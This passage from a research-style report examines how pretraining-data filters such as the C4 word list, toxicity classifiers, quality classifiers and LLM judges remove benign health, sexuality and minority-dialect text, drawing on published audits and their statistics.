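The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The pages it removed were on average more than three times as long as those it kept, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word, even if the page has little to do with sex.

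The word-list filter gets both sample passages wrong. It removes the whole page with the leaflet because the text contains "penis", "anal" and "sex", which are all on the list. It keeps the story, which contains no listed word. If the story had used crude language, the filter would have removed both. Developers could keep the leaflet by taking those three words off the list, but then more pornography would get through.

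Newer corpora have mostly relaxed the rule or dropped it. FineWeb's developers tested C4's other rules and adopted most of them, but do not name the word list among them. Lucie's developers still removed documents containing toxic words in 2025. *From Data to Device* uses the German and English versions of the Shutterstock list, but removes a text only if the proportion of profane words exceeds a limit. This would keep a long textbook chapter that mentions the penis twice, but might remove a short leaflet with three listed words in one sentence.

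### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier works like the statistical programs that library vendors used to sort pages, but it learns from texts that people have labeled toxic or harmless. It scores each new text, and the developer removes those that score above a threshold.

Developers have mostly used classifiers built by others or trained their own on existing data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) lists several examples. The developers of the Pile, an early open corpus, used profanity-check. Google used Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service, for its Gopher and Gemini models. For Dolma, the corpus behind the first Olmo model, the Allen Institute trained a classifier on online comments that people had labeled for traits such as insult, obscenity and threat. The comments came from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective. Judging a comment usually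 means deciding whether one person is abusing another, so a classifier trained on comments may not do as well on a leaflet, a court ruling or a novel.

The Dolma classifier used fastText, a simple program that gives each word a learned weight and combines the weights into a score. It is fast enough to run on billions of pages, but it takes little account of sentence structure. If "penis" appeared mostly in obscene comments in the classifier's training data, the word will raise the leaflet's score too.

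No threshold is correct in itself, so a developer typically reads samples at different scores, checks how much text each threshold would leave, and picks one. Suppose the story scores 0.6 for sexual content and the leaflet 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 removes only the story, 0.3 removes both, and 0.7 keeps both. But the leaflet might well score higher than the story because it names body parts and the story does not. Then no threshold can remove the story and keep the leaflet. A classifier trained only to find insults and threats would probably keep both.

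*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) shows how inaccurate a plausible threshold can be. Its developers ran a safety classifier over their corpus and treated scores of 3 or more as harmful, which covered 4.7% of documents. They then checked 975 documents that the classifier had rated as severely harmful. Only 2.7% were severely harmful, and 61% were benign. Typical mistakes included domain registration records, source code and chemical safety data sheets. The developers used the scores to choose documents for further annotation, but deleting those rated severe would have removed mostly benign documents. The audit also found that the classifier rarely scored a flagged document too low, but it did not measure how many harmful documents the classifier had failed to flag.

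### Layout rules and quality classifiers

Quality filters remove far more text than toxicity filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions. The Shutterstock list, which they applied to single sentences rather than whole pages, removed between 1.6% and 4.2%, depending on the gender and origin of the people named. Two quality classifiers removed between 11% and 45%.

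The simplest quality filters are rules about layout. C4's developers dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark and every page that contained a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. When FineWeb's developers tested these rules, the punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the text.

They replaced it with milder rules, chosen more systematically. They compared a better and a worse set of web pages on more than 50 measurements and used values that were more common in the worse set to set 16 candidate thresholds. They then trained small models on the text each candidate rule left and kept the three rules that raised test scores most. One removes a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

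These rules ignore subject matter, but they could still remove the leaflet, because health leaflets often consist of headings and short bullet points rather than the full paragraphs of a story. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says standard layout rules would also have removed 80% to 88% of the text in each of Beam's web collections on mathematics, code and science, so Beam's developers separated those pages first and wrote different rules for them. *CuraWeb* (2026) also exempted such pages and discarded some standard rules that removed too much good writing.

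A quality classifier compares a page with a reference collection. Joseph Janes's reviewers made a similar comparison when they asked whether a blocked site resembled material already in libraries. The developers of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, then removed web pages that were too unlike them. Another early method was to train a small language model on Wikipedia and measure how badly it predicted each page. *What's in the Box?* (2021) found that this second method removed many sites with sexual content but much less of the hate speech, though nobody had designed it to detect either.

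*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a widely used newer version. Its developers trained a fastText classifier to tell a reference collection from randomly chosen web pages, using single words and pairs of adjacent words. They then scored the corpus and kept the highest-scoring pages. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), they built the reference collection from artificial examples of an assistant following instructions and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, rather than from Wikipedia. A page's "quality" score therefore largely reflects how closely it resembles a helpful answer.

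This classifier would probably rank the leaflet above the story, correctly, but mainly because the leaflet gives instructions. It might well keep a pornographic page written as friendly advice and reject a clinic's page that mostly lists opening hours and symptoms.

### Language models as judges

Many recent pipelines use a large language model to classify pages. The developer writes a prompt describing what to look for, much as library filter vendors wrote category definitions for their reviewers. Running a large model on every page would cost too much, so developers usually have it label a sample and then train a small classifier to predict those labels.

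FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, shows how this works:

1. The developers asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to score 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on knowledge at grade-school and middle-school level so that it would not favor highly technical pages.
2. They trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these scores and used the other 50,000 to test it.
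3. They ran the small classifier on all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of processing on high-end chips.
4. They tried several thresholds and chose a minimum score of 3, which gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and reasoning and other tests. This kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

On the test pages, the small classifier scored 82% on a measure that combines precision and recall. But Penedo and colleagues treated Llama's scores as the correct answers, so the figure shows how closely the classifier matched Llama. If Llama scored pages on sexual health too low, a classifier that matched it perfectly would do the same. Imitation can also introduce new mistakes. In the AliceAI pipeline, a small classifier rejected useful pages that a larger one had ranked highly.

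Beam's developers tested their own quality classifier and existing ones on a small set of difficult pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. They measured the chance that a classifier would score a good page above a bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The DataComp-LM classifier scored 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's scored 0.52. Beam's classifier, trained on several hundred thousand judgments by a language model, scored 0.91. The developers picked the pages to expose particular weaknesses, so the results reveal little about error rates on ordinary pages, but they suggest that the two public classifiers are unreliable on writing that is good but might offend.

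A language model can also sort pages by subject. In *CuraWeb*, the model has to choose one of 23 subjects, which include "Adult", "Health" and "Sensitive Subjects". A capable model should put the story under "Adult" and the leaflet under "Health", because it can distinguish passages by their purpose. Of all the methods here, this one is the most likely to separate the two for the right reason. Some pages would still be hard to place. Advice for survivors of sexual assault, for example, could fit either "Health" or "Sensitive Subjects", and whether it was kept would depend on what the developer did with each category.

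A text's harm is harder to judge than its subject because harm depends on context, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guardrail models, which are language models that check messages to and from chatbots. None of the filters flagged an advertisement for cannabis gummies, but two of the guardrail models labeled it unsafe and the third labeled it controversial. All three guardrail models also flagged a sentence that one human reviewer wanted to keep because it expressed a political view that the model being trained would otherwise lose. A broader definition of harm catches more of what the older filters miss, but also more text that people have reason to keep.

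### What developers use now, and what they disclose

Older methods remain in use alongside the newer ones. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most developers still use simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful text, such as pages from particular addresses or with explicit profanity. URL blocklists and layout rules are standard in the recent open corpora described above. C4's one-word rule is now less common, and developers increasingly judge quality by a language model's labels rather than by similarity to Wikipedia. Developers no longer train large models only on unfiltered text from trusted sources, as Google did with Wikipedia and books for BERT in 2018, because those sources do not contain enough text.

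These descriptions come mainly from developers who publish their methods, and many do not. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to removing harmful content. These included the word lists, blocklists and classifiers described above, but also vaguer ones, such as filtering according to the company's safety policy. Reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, did not mention filtering harmful content. Their developers may still have filtered it, since the survey covers only what companies disclose.

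The survey also found that descriptions had become more generic. Developers of some earlier models and corpora released their filtering code or their data, and C4 is available both with and without its word-list filter. By contrast, the report on Google's Gemma says little more than that the company used rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content". This description does not show which words, training data or thresholds the company used.

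Reports from 2025 and 2026 only partly fit that trend. The Olmo 3, FineWeb2 and Lucie reports describe their filtering steps in detail. Reflection gives unusually full figures for Beam's quality filtering. After removing duplicates, it had 47 trillion tokens of general English web text. Rules reduced this to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier then reduced it to 6.7 trillion. Reflection is much less specific about harmful content, which it says it filtered out during pretraining along with personal information.

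Penedo and colleagues write that developers often treat their choices about training data as "closely guarded trade secrets". Library filter vendors were just as secretive, but Edelman could still test their products from the outside. Outsiders can test a training filter only if its developer releases the filter or the text it removed.

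## Do training-data filters remove benign writing on health and sexuality?

Training-data filters have removed pages on medicine, infant care and same-sex marriage along with pornography. The number of benign pages they remove is much less clear, because most audits have counted mentions of groups of people rather than pages on a subject.

### What the C4 word list removed

The first detailed evidence came from Dodge and colleagues, who compared C4 with a version made without its word list. They randomly sampled 100,000 of the pages the list had removed and used a program to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. The program gave the most weight to words that were common on a page but rare elsewhere, so a page about breastfeeding would tend to be grouped with other pages about babies.

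Only 16 of the 50 clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31% of the removed pages. Other clusters covered medicine, science, infant care, religion, law, politics and video games. Not all of the other 69% of removals were mistakes, because some clusters consisted of hate speech, which C4's developers also wanted to remove. The descriptions also apply to whole clusters rather than to each page, so a medical cluster could include spam for erection pills, and a largely sexual one could include a sex-education page.

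Dodge and colleagues then looked for pages that mentioned particular groups, using 22 search patterns for words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each pattern they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between mentioning the group and being removed, which can be written as:

PMI = log (share of pages mentioning the group that the list removed ÷ share of all pages that the list removed)

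A score of zero means the list removed pages mentioning the group at the same rate as pages in general, and a positive score means it removed those pages more often. Words about sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") scored highest, and words for racial and ethnic groups scored lower. Part of the reason is probably that pages about anyone's sexuality tend to contain words on the list, since "heterosexual" also scored high.

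The researchers also read a small random sample of the removed pages, apparently 50 for each word. They found that 22% of the sampled pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Because the samples were so small, the true figures could plausibly be from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

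Most of the removed pages with these words were therefore the kind of material the list was meant to catch. But these percentages show only what share of those removals were mistakes. Working out what share of the benign writing about gay people C4 lost would also require a count of the benign pages that the list let through.

The list also affected the vocabulary of T5, the language model that Google trained on C4. A language model processes text in pieces taken from a fixed vocabulary, and the English part of T5's vocabulary came from the filtered corpus. Because that corpus had no pages containing "sex", T5 has no single piece for the word and splits it into "s" and "ex".

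Dodge and colleagues advised developers not to filter web text with word lists. They argued that hateful or lewd writing often contains no listed word, and that how offensive a word is depends on who uses it and where.

### Which groups the filters flag most

In June 2026, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* extended this kind of audit to more filters and newer text. Marco Stranisci, A Pranav and colleagues took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and picked out sentences that mentioned a person's gender or origin. They ran four pretraining filters on these sentences:

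- the C4 word list
- Hatebase, a list of slurs
- the toxicity classifier made for the Dolma corpus
- HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse

They compared these with three guardrail models: Llama Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, and MD-Judge from a research project on safety testing. Guardrails normally check a chatbot's messages rather than pretraining text, but they are a useful comparison because they are language models and can in principle take a sentence's purpose into account.

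The table shows the percentage of sentences about each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
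| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The word list and all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people (those who are not transgender). They also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men. The other three filters showed little difference, except that Hatebase flagged fewer sentences about transgender people, because the slurs it lists mostly target other groups.

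According to the paper, the rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so the 77% figure doesn't measure how much of all writing about transgender people the word list removes. Such rates can differ between groups even when a filter flags the same share of all sentences about each group. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about group A and 1,000 about group B, and the word list flags 40 of each. If the other filters flag 10 more sentences about A and 40 more about B, the word list's rate is 80% for A (40 of 50) and 50% for B (40 of 80), even though it flagged 4% of all the sentences about each group.

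The published rates also do not quite fit the paper's description. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to about 77%. Some sentences must therefore have passed all four filters, at least at the thresholds used for the table. Either way, the set was heavily selected. In a more ordinary sample of sentences that named people (described below), the same word list flagged no more than about 4% for any group.

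A high rate also doesn't show that the flagged sentences were benign. The word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, while the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% could mean that many of the sentences came from similar pages, such as sexual advertisements. If so, the word list and Llama Guard might have been right about most of them.

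### Why the guardrails agreed with the word list

The audit used a statistic called Cohen's kappa to measure how far any two systems agreed. Kappa is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree. The C4 word list scored 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with all the guardrails. The researchers concluded that the guardrails' decisions were strongly associated with the kind of vocabulary found on such word lists.

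The language models agreed most with the C4 list, the crudest of the four filters, probably because both target sexual content. Guardrails are designed to flag it among other harms, and the C4 list is the only one of the four filters aimed mainly at sexual vocabulary. Both will flag an escort advertisement that contains the word "sex", the list because of the word and the guardrail because of the subject. Hatebase looks for slurs, and the Dolma classifier looks for insults and threats as well as obscenity. HateBERT flagged only about one sentence in 1,000, so it could not agree much with a guardrail that flagged a third of them.

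Llama Guard's lower score fits this explanation, because it often flags other kinds of content. The audit also ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, taken from the same documents. More than two-thirds of the sentences that Llama Guard labeled unsafe in that set concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was built to detect.

The test also gave each guardrail only one sentence at a time, as if a user had typed it to a chatbot, without the rest of the page. A sentence about erections looks more suspicious alone than in the middle of a urology leaflet. Agreement with the word list is therefore weak evidence that guardrails merely react to words. A better test would use pairs of sentences with the same vocabulary but different purposes, such as a line from a condom leaflet and a line from a pornographic story.

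### Would people have kept the flagged sentences?

Two linguistics undergraduates, a man and a woman, judged whether they would remove each of 500 of the sentences, and could also describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged.

These figures don't measure the filters' usual error rates, because the researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, where a flag is most likely to be wrong. Pornography that every system flags would be underrepresented. The two students also agreed only moderately. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both usually answered "keep". Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46.

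Another difficulty is that the researchers asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, rather than to judge whether it was the kind of thing a filter was meant to catch. The students would have kept a sentence advertising call girls in Hyderabad because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented. They would have removed a similar sentence about webcam performers because it treated them as sexual objects. A developer who wants to exclude sexual advertising would probably remove both. Joseph Janes's study of library filters had the same difficulty, because it asked whether blocked sites were worth having.

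The most common reason for keeping a sentence, which applied to 76 of the 500, was that it contained practical information. One of these sentences explained how to examine a wart by scraping off a little rough skin to expose the tiny blood clots inside. One student wanted to keep it because people with warts would otherwise lose useful health information. The C4 word list, Hatebase and HateBERT did not flag the sentence, but the Dolma classifier did. Llama Guard and MD-Judge labeled it safe, while Qwen3Guard labeled it controversial in the category "Unethical Acts".

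The Dolma classifier scores text mostly by its individual words, so "blood" and "scrape" may have raised the score, though this is a guess. A single sentence can't show how often such mistakes happen, but it does show that a developer who replaces the word list with a toxicity classifier may lose the leaflet on warts while keeping the one on condoms that the word list would have removed.

Automated systems also flagged writing about gay life that the students would have kept. The paper gives the example of a sentence praising two characters, a "baby dyke" and a drag queen who seems to stand in for the activist Sylvia Rivera.

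### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark of seven filters, first released in March 2025, gives a better idea of how much these filters remove from ordinary web text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, found people's names in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people drawn mainly from Wikidata. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify.

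The table shows the share of these mentions that four of the seven filters removed. "Postcolonial" is the study's term for people from formerly colonized countries and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
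| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Compared with mentions of men, the word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often, and the toxicity classifier removed them two to three times as often. The quality classifiers removed more mentions of men than of women.

Some of the difference in the word list's results arises because the filter removes material it was meant to remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier checked the occupations of the people whose mentions the harm filters removed. Among Western women, the most common was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common occupations in the full samples. Among men, the occupations were much the same as in the full samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing some of this material is not necessarily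 bad, although it leaves certain groups of women less represented.

Other removals were clearly mistakes. The five most common matches from the C4 list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in the test named a person, so some of the matches for "dick" were probably the name Dick. The slur list did worse, with "married to" and "of white" among its five most common matches.

The word list has little effect on the balance between women and men. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after (the second figure is calculated from the study's data). The quality classifier based on Reddit links raises their share to 24.7% because it removes much more text. This increase has little to do with protecting anyone from harmful writing. The classifier based on Wikipedia removed about 15% of all sentences but kept at least 90% of those the harm filters had flagged.

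These percentages probably understate what the word list did to C4, where a match cost the whole page and not just a sentence.

### Images and their captions

Developers also filter the captioned pictures used to train image generators. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a common filtering method on CommonPool, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. The method uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches its picture, and developers keep only the highest-scoring 30%. An earlier step is supposed to remove sexual material.

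The researchers ran the CLIP filter on 12.8 million pairs and searched the captions for the same identity words that Dodge and colleagues had used. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "transgender" were less likely to pass than captions with other identity words. C4 showed the same pattern, even though CLIP was not designed to detect offensive content.

The filter also changed the mix of people in the pictures. Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-recognition software to estimate the gender and age of people in about 11,000 pictures that showed a single face. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42% before filtering and by 64% after. Among people under 20, pictures of girls and young women passed the filter more often than pictures of boys and young men, but among older people, pictures of men passed more often.

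Some explicit material still got through. In a sample of about 400,000 pairs, 4,104 came from websites that an internet security company had classed as pornographic, violent or otherwise unsuitable for work. The researchers read those captions and found 211 sexually explicit ones, all of which had passed the earlier filter. CLIP then removed all but 11 of them. Even so, a caption could be removed for mentioning a lesbian couple while a few pornographic ones remained.

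This evidence is weaker than the C4 audit for judging whether filters remove benign writing about sexuality. The study did not check how many of the rejected captions were harmless or matched their pictures well. Captions may also be more careful on some kinds of website than on others, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that a word like "gay" causes a caption to fail. A simpler possible explanation is that CLIP gives higher scores to captions that describe what is visible, and a photograph rarely shows that someone is bisexual.

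### How much health writing is lost?

No one appears to have published a count of the medical or sexual-health pages that any harm filter removes from a pretraining corpus. No study of training-data filters is comparable to the JAMA study of library filters. The C4 audit lists medicine and health among the subjects removed but does not give the number of pages.

The closest thing to a count of removals by subject is for quality filters. *AboutMe* (2024) sorted websites into 50 topics using their "about" pages, then tested the rules DeepMind wrote for Gopher, which remove pages for faults such as being too short or too repetitive. The rules removed 21% of pages in each of two health topics, one centered on doctors and patients and the other on health and mental care, compared with 47% for women's fashion, 40% for online shopping and 19% for law. Health sites lost a smaller share of their pages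 than most, probably because they tend to have longer passages of ordinary prose than shops do.

Other quality filters in the study had mixed effects on health pages. One measured how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia could predict each page. When the researchers kept only the best-scoring 10% of all pages, they kept 16% of the medical pages. Another filter used a classifier that compared pages with Wikipedia articles. When the researchers removed the worst-scoring 10% of all pages, they removed 16% of those on a related topic that combined insurance, care and dentistry. These results show little about sexual health, since none of these filters screens for sexual words and the study did not treat sexual health as a separate topic.

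Filters for dangerous knowledge can also remove health writing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filters meant to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. Among the removed documents, the developers found many biomedical, virology and public-health papers. Common mistakes included discussions of COVID-19 and nontechnical documents about pandemics. Most of the removals from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably wrong. The developers concluded that their filters probably had high false-positive rates, but they did not measure those rates on the actual training data because people would have had to label too much of it.

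A count would also have to separate mistakes from deliberate omissions. RefinedWeb, for example, has no pages from ncbi.nlm.nih.gov, where the US National Library of Medicine publishes a large amount of medical research. Penedo and colleagues excluded the site, along with Wikipedia and other well-regarded sources, so that developers could add them separately without duplication. Counting every medical page missing from RefinedWeb as a mistake would greatly overstate its filters' errors.

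The C4 audit allows a rough guess at how many health pages were removed. The word list removed about 30 million pages, and the 34 of 50 clusters that were not largely sexual held 69% of them, or about 2% each on average. A medical cluster of average size would contain about 600,000 pages. The real number could easily be several times larger or smaller, because clusters vary in size and health pages may be spread over more than one. Even with an exact number, the share of C4's health writing that was lost would be unknown, because nobody has counted the health pages that remained.

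C4's filter almost certainly removed a much larger share of pages on sexual health than on other medical subjects. A useful page about contraception or sexually transmitted infections can hardly avoid every word on the C4 list, while a page about diabetes easily can, unless it is long enough to mention the disease's effects on sex. Library filters in the JAMA study also disproportionately blocked pages on sexual health. C4's rule was probably harsher on these pages than mild library filters, because one listed word was enough to remove a page.

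However, C4 is a poor guide to what newer corpora lose, because many of their developers have dropped or relaxed the one-word rule. Toxicity classifiers remove much less text overall, but they could still remove a far larger share of the writing on sexual health than of the writing on an average subject. Developers could check this by comparing the amount of text on each subject before and after filtering. Anyone could do the same for C4, since the filtered and unfiltered versions are both public.

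## Do they remove minority dialects more often than standard English?

C4's word list removed 42% of the documents that a dialect detector classed as African American Language (AAL), but only 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. Later tests of toxicity and quality classifiers mostly found a similar disparity. The main doubt is whether the detector is accurate, because native speakers who checked documents it had classed as AAL found features of the language in fewer than half.

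African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Many, but not all, African Americans use it, as do some other people. Speakers can say "he be driving" to mean that he drives regularly, and can leave out "is", as in "he at home". Most studies compare AAL with the English associated with white Americans, which is also the variety common on Wikipedia.

### Why a filter may misread a dialect

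People who label a toxicity classifier's training examples may mark ordinary expressions as rude if they don't speak the dialect, and the classifier will learn to do the same. Annotators' attitudes can also affect the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American Language as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

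Some words offend in one community but not in another. In AAL, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Google's Perspective service gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, while a similar greeting with a form of the N-word that many Black speakers use among friends scored 90%. Both "ass" and that form of the N-word are on the C4 word list, so C4's filter would have removed any page containing either AAL sentence.

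Filters seem to misjudge slurs that a community has reclaimed more often than ordinary swearing. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test of four hate-speech detectors, which classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. In another study they cite, a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults to cope with hostility, and the service scored these as real insults.

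Quality classifiers may also give a well-written page a lower score for unfamiliar spellings and grammar, because their reference text is mostly in standard English. Programs that identify a page's language have a similar weakness. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) checked 300 tweets that such a program had classed as not English and found only three that were clearly in another language. However, the language of a tweet is harder to identify than that of a full web page because tweets are short.

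### Toxicity classifiers trained on tweets

Sap and colleagues were the first to trace this problem from annotators' labels to the classifiers trained on them. They used two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that online workers had labeled for abuse. In both, workers more often labeled a tweet offensive or abusive when it was more likely to be in AAL.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that workers had not called offensive, the first classifier wrongly labeled 46.3% of those in AAL as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second wrongly labeled tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% for AAL and 4.5% for White-aligned English. The first classifier also labeled 7.9% of the offensive or hateful tweets in White-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in AAL.

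These rates are based on the assumption that the workers' labels are correct. If workers marked some harmless AAL tweets as offensive, the classifiers' true error rates on AAL would be even higher.

The researchers also ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. It was about 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if the author was African American. This comparison doesn't depend on software that guesses a tweet's dialect, but it assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

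In a separate experiment, workers rated 1,351 tweets. When the instructions did not mention dialect, workers said in 42.5% of the ratings of AAL tweets that the tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the author. It does not show which labels were right, because three-quarters of the workers were white and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

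Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets. The classifiers tended to flag African American Language (AAL) as abusive at substantially higher rates than standard English. At least some of this is avoidable. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier in a way that discouraged it from using signs of AAL as evidence of hate speech. This substantially reduced its false positive rate on AAL, and it detected hate speech almost as well.

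All these studies tested tweets, so their percentages don't apply directly to web pages. The same problem could still affect a pretraining corpus, because people labeled the online comments used to train Dolma's toxicity classifier in much the same way.

### What the C4 word list removed

Dodge and colleagues measured dialect on web pages by running a dialect detector on C4 with and without C4's word-list filter. The last figure in the table is calculated from the other three.

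| Variety, according to the detector | Share removed by the word list | Share of C4 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison for AAL in *Data Caricatures*. They found that the word list cut the number of AAL documents from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37%, while C4 as a whole shrank by about 8%. They used the same detector, so the small difference from 42% probably comes from how the two teams processed the text.

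The word list's tendency to remove long documents probably doesn't explain the gap. In another corpus that Deas and colleagues sampled, African American Language documents were about a third shorter on average than standard English documents.

Song lyrics explain only some of the removals. Deas and colleagues found eight-token strings from a large collection of hip-hop lyrics in nearly 15% of the AAL documents before the word list was applied, and in 12% of those that remained afterward. The word list must therefore have removed about half of the documents with matches, but also about 35% of the others. Some of those others probably contained lyrics too, because the collection was incomplete.

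### How reliable is the dialect detector?

Blodgett and colleagues built the detector from 60 million tweets with known locations. They combined these with census data on race and ethnicity so that the detector could learn which words were typical of each group. For a new text, it estimates the probability of each of the four varieties in the table above. The C4 auditors assigned each document to the most probable one.

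Much of the research on this question depends on this one program. Sap and colleagues used it to identify dialect, and *How AI Fails* (2025) used its estimates to select 10,000 tweets in each variety to test a toxicity model. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, calls recognizing dialect from written text "tricky and contended" and recommends using labels from people where possible.

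Deas and colleagues asked three native AAL speakers, all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, to check C4 documents that the detector had classed as AAL.

| Detector's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Share in which native speakers found AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

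The detector did worst on documents where it gave African American Language (AAL) the highest probability. Many of the documents without AAL features were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, rather than sentences. Others were in different varieties of English, including Hawaiian Creole.

The native speakers also saw none of the documents with an AAL probability below 50%, which made up at least three-quarters of the AAL count. These were counted because AAL was still the most probable of four options. Only about 60,000 documents had a probability above 50%.

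The detector's mistakes could have made the word list look more or less harmful to AAL than it was. The detector and the word list respond to some of the same words. Sap and colleagues give "ass" and a form of the N-word as examples of AAL markers, and both are on the word list. A document with these words is more likely to be counted as AAL and certain to be removed. AAL writing without them is less likely to be counted and more likely to be kept, so the 42% may overstate the loss of AAL writing as a whole.

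But the native speakers found AAL more often in the documents the word list had removed than in those it had kept, so the detector's false alarms were concentrated in the documents C4 kept. Without those false alarms, the measured share of AAL documents removed would have been higher.

A word list can't detect grammar, so grammatical features provide a partial check on whether the filter removed real African American Language (AAL). Deas and colleagues used another program to look for 17 grammatical features of AAL in the documents, and every one became less frequent after filtering. The most common feature before filtering, leaving out "is" or "are", became much less common. This suggests that the word list did remove real AAL, although the researchers looked only at documents that the dialect detector had given at least some probability of being AAL.

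### Not all of the removed text was a loss

Some text with features of AAL imitates or mocks it. The native speakers thought that 51% of the documents with such features in the filtered version of C4 were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written. The rest included companies' social media posts that borrowed Black slang and forum posts that exaggerated it. A model trained on such text could learn a caricature of AAL.

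The native speakers also rated whether each text reinforced stereotypes and whether it would be appropriate for a language model to generate. By these ratings, harmful text was less common after filtering, so the word list partly worked as intended. However, the speakers still rated 24.5% of the remaining AAL texts as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate.

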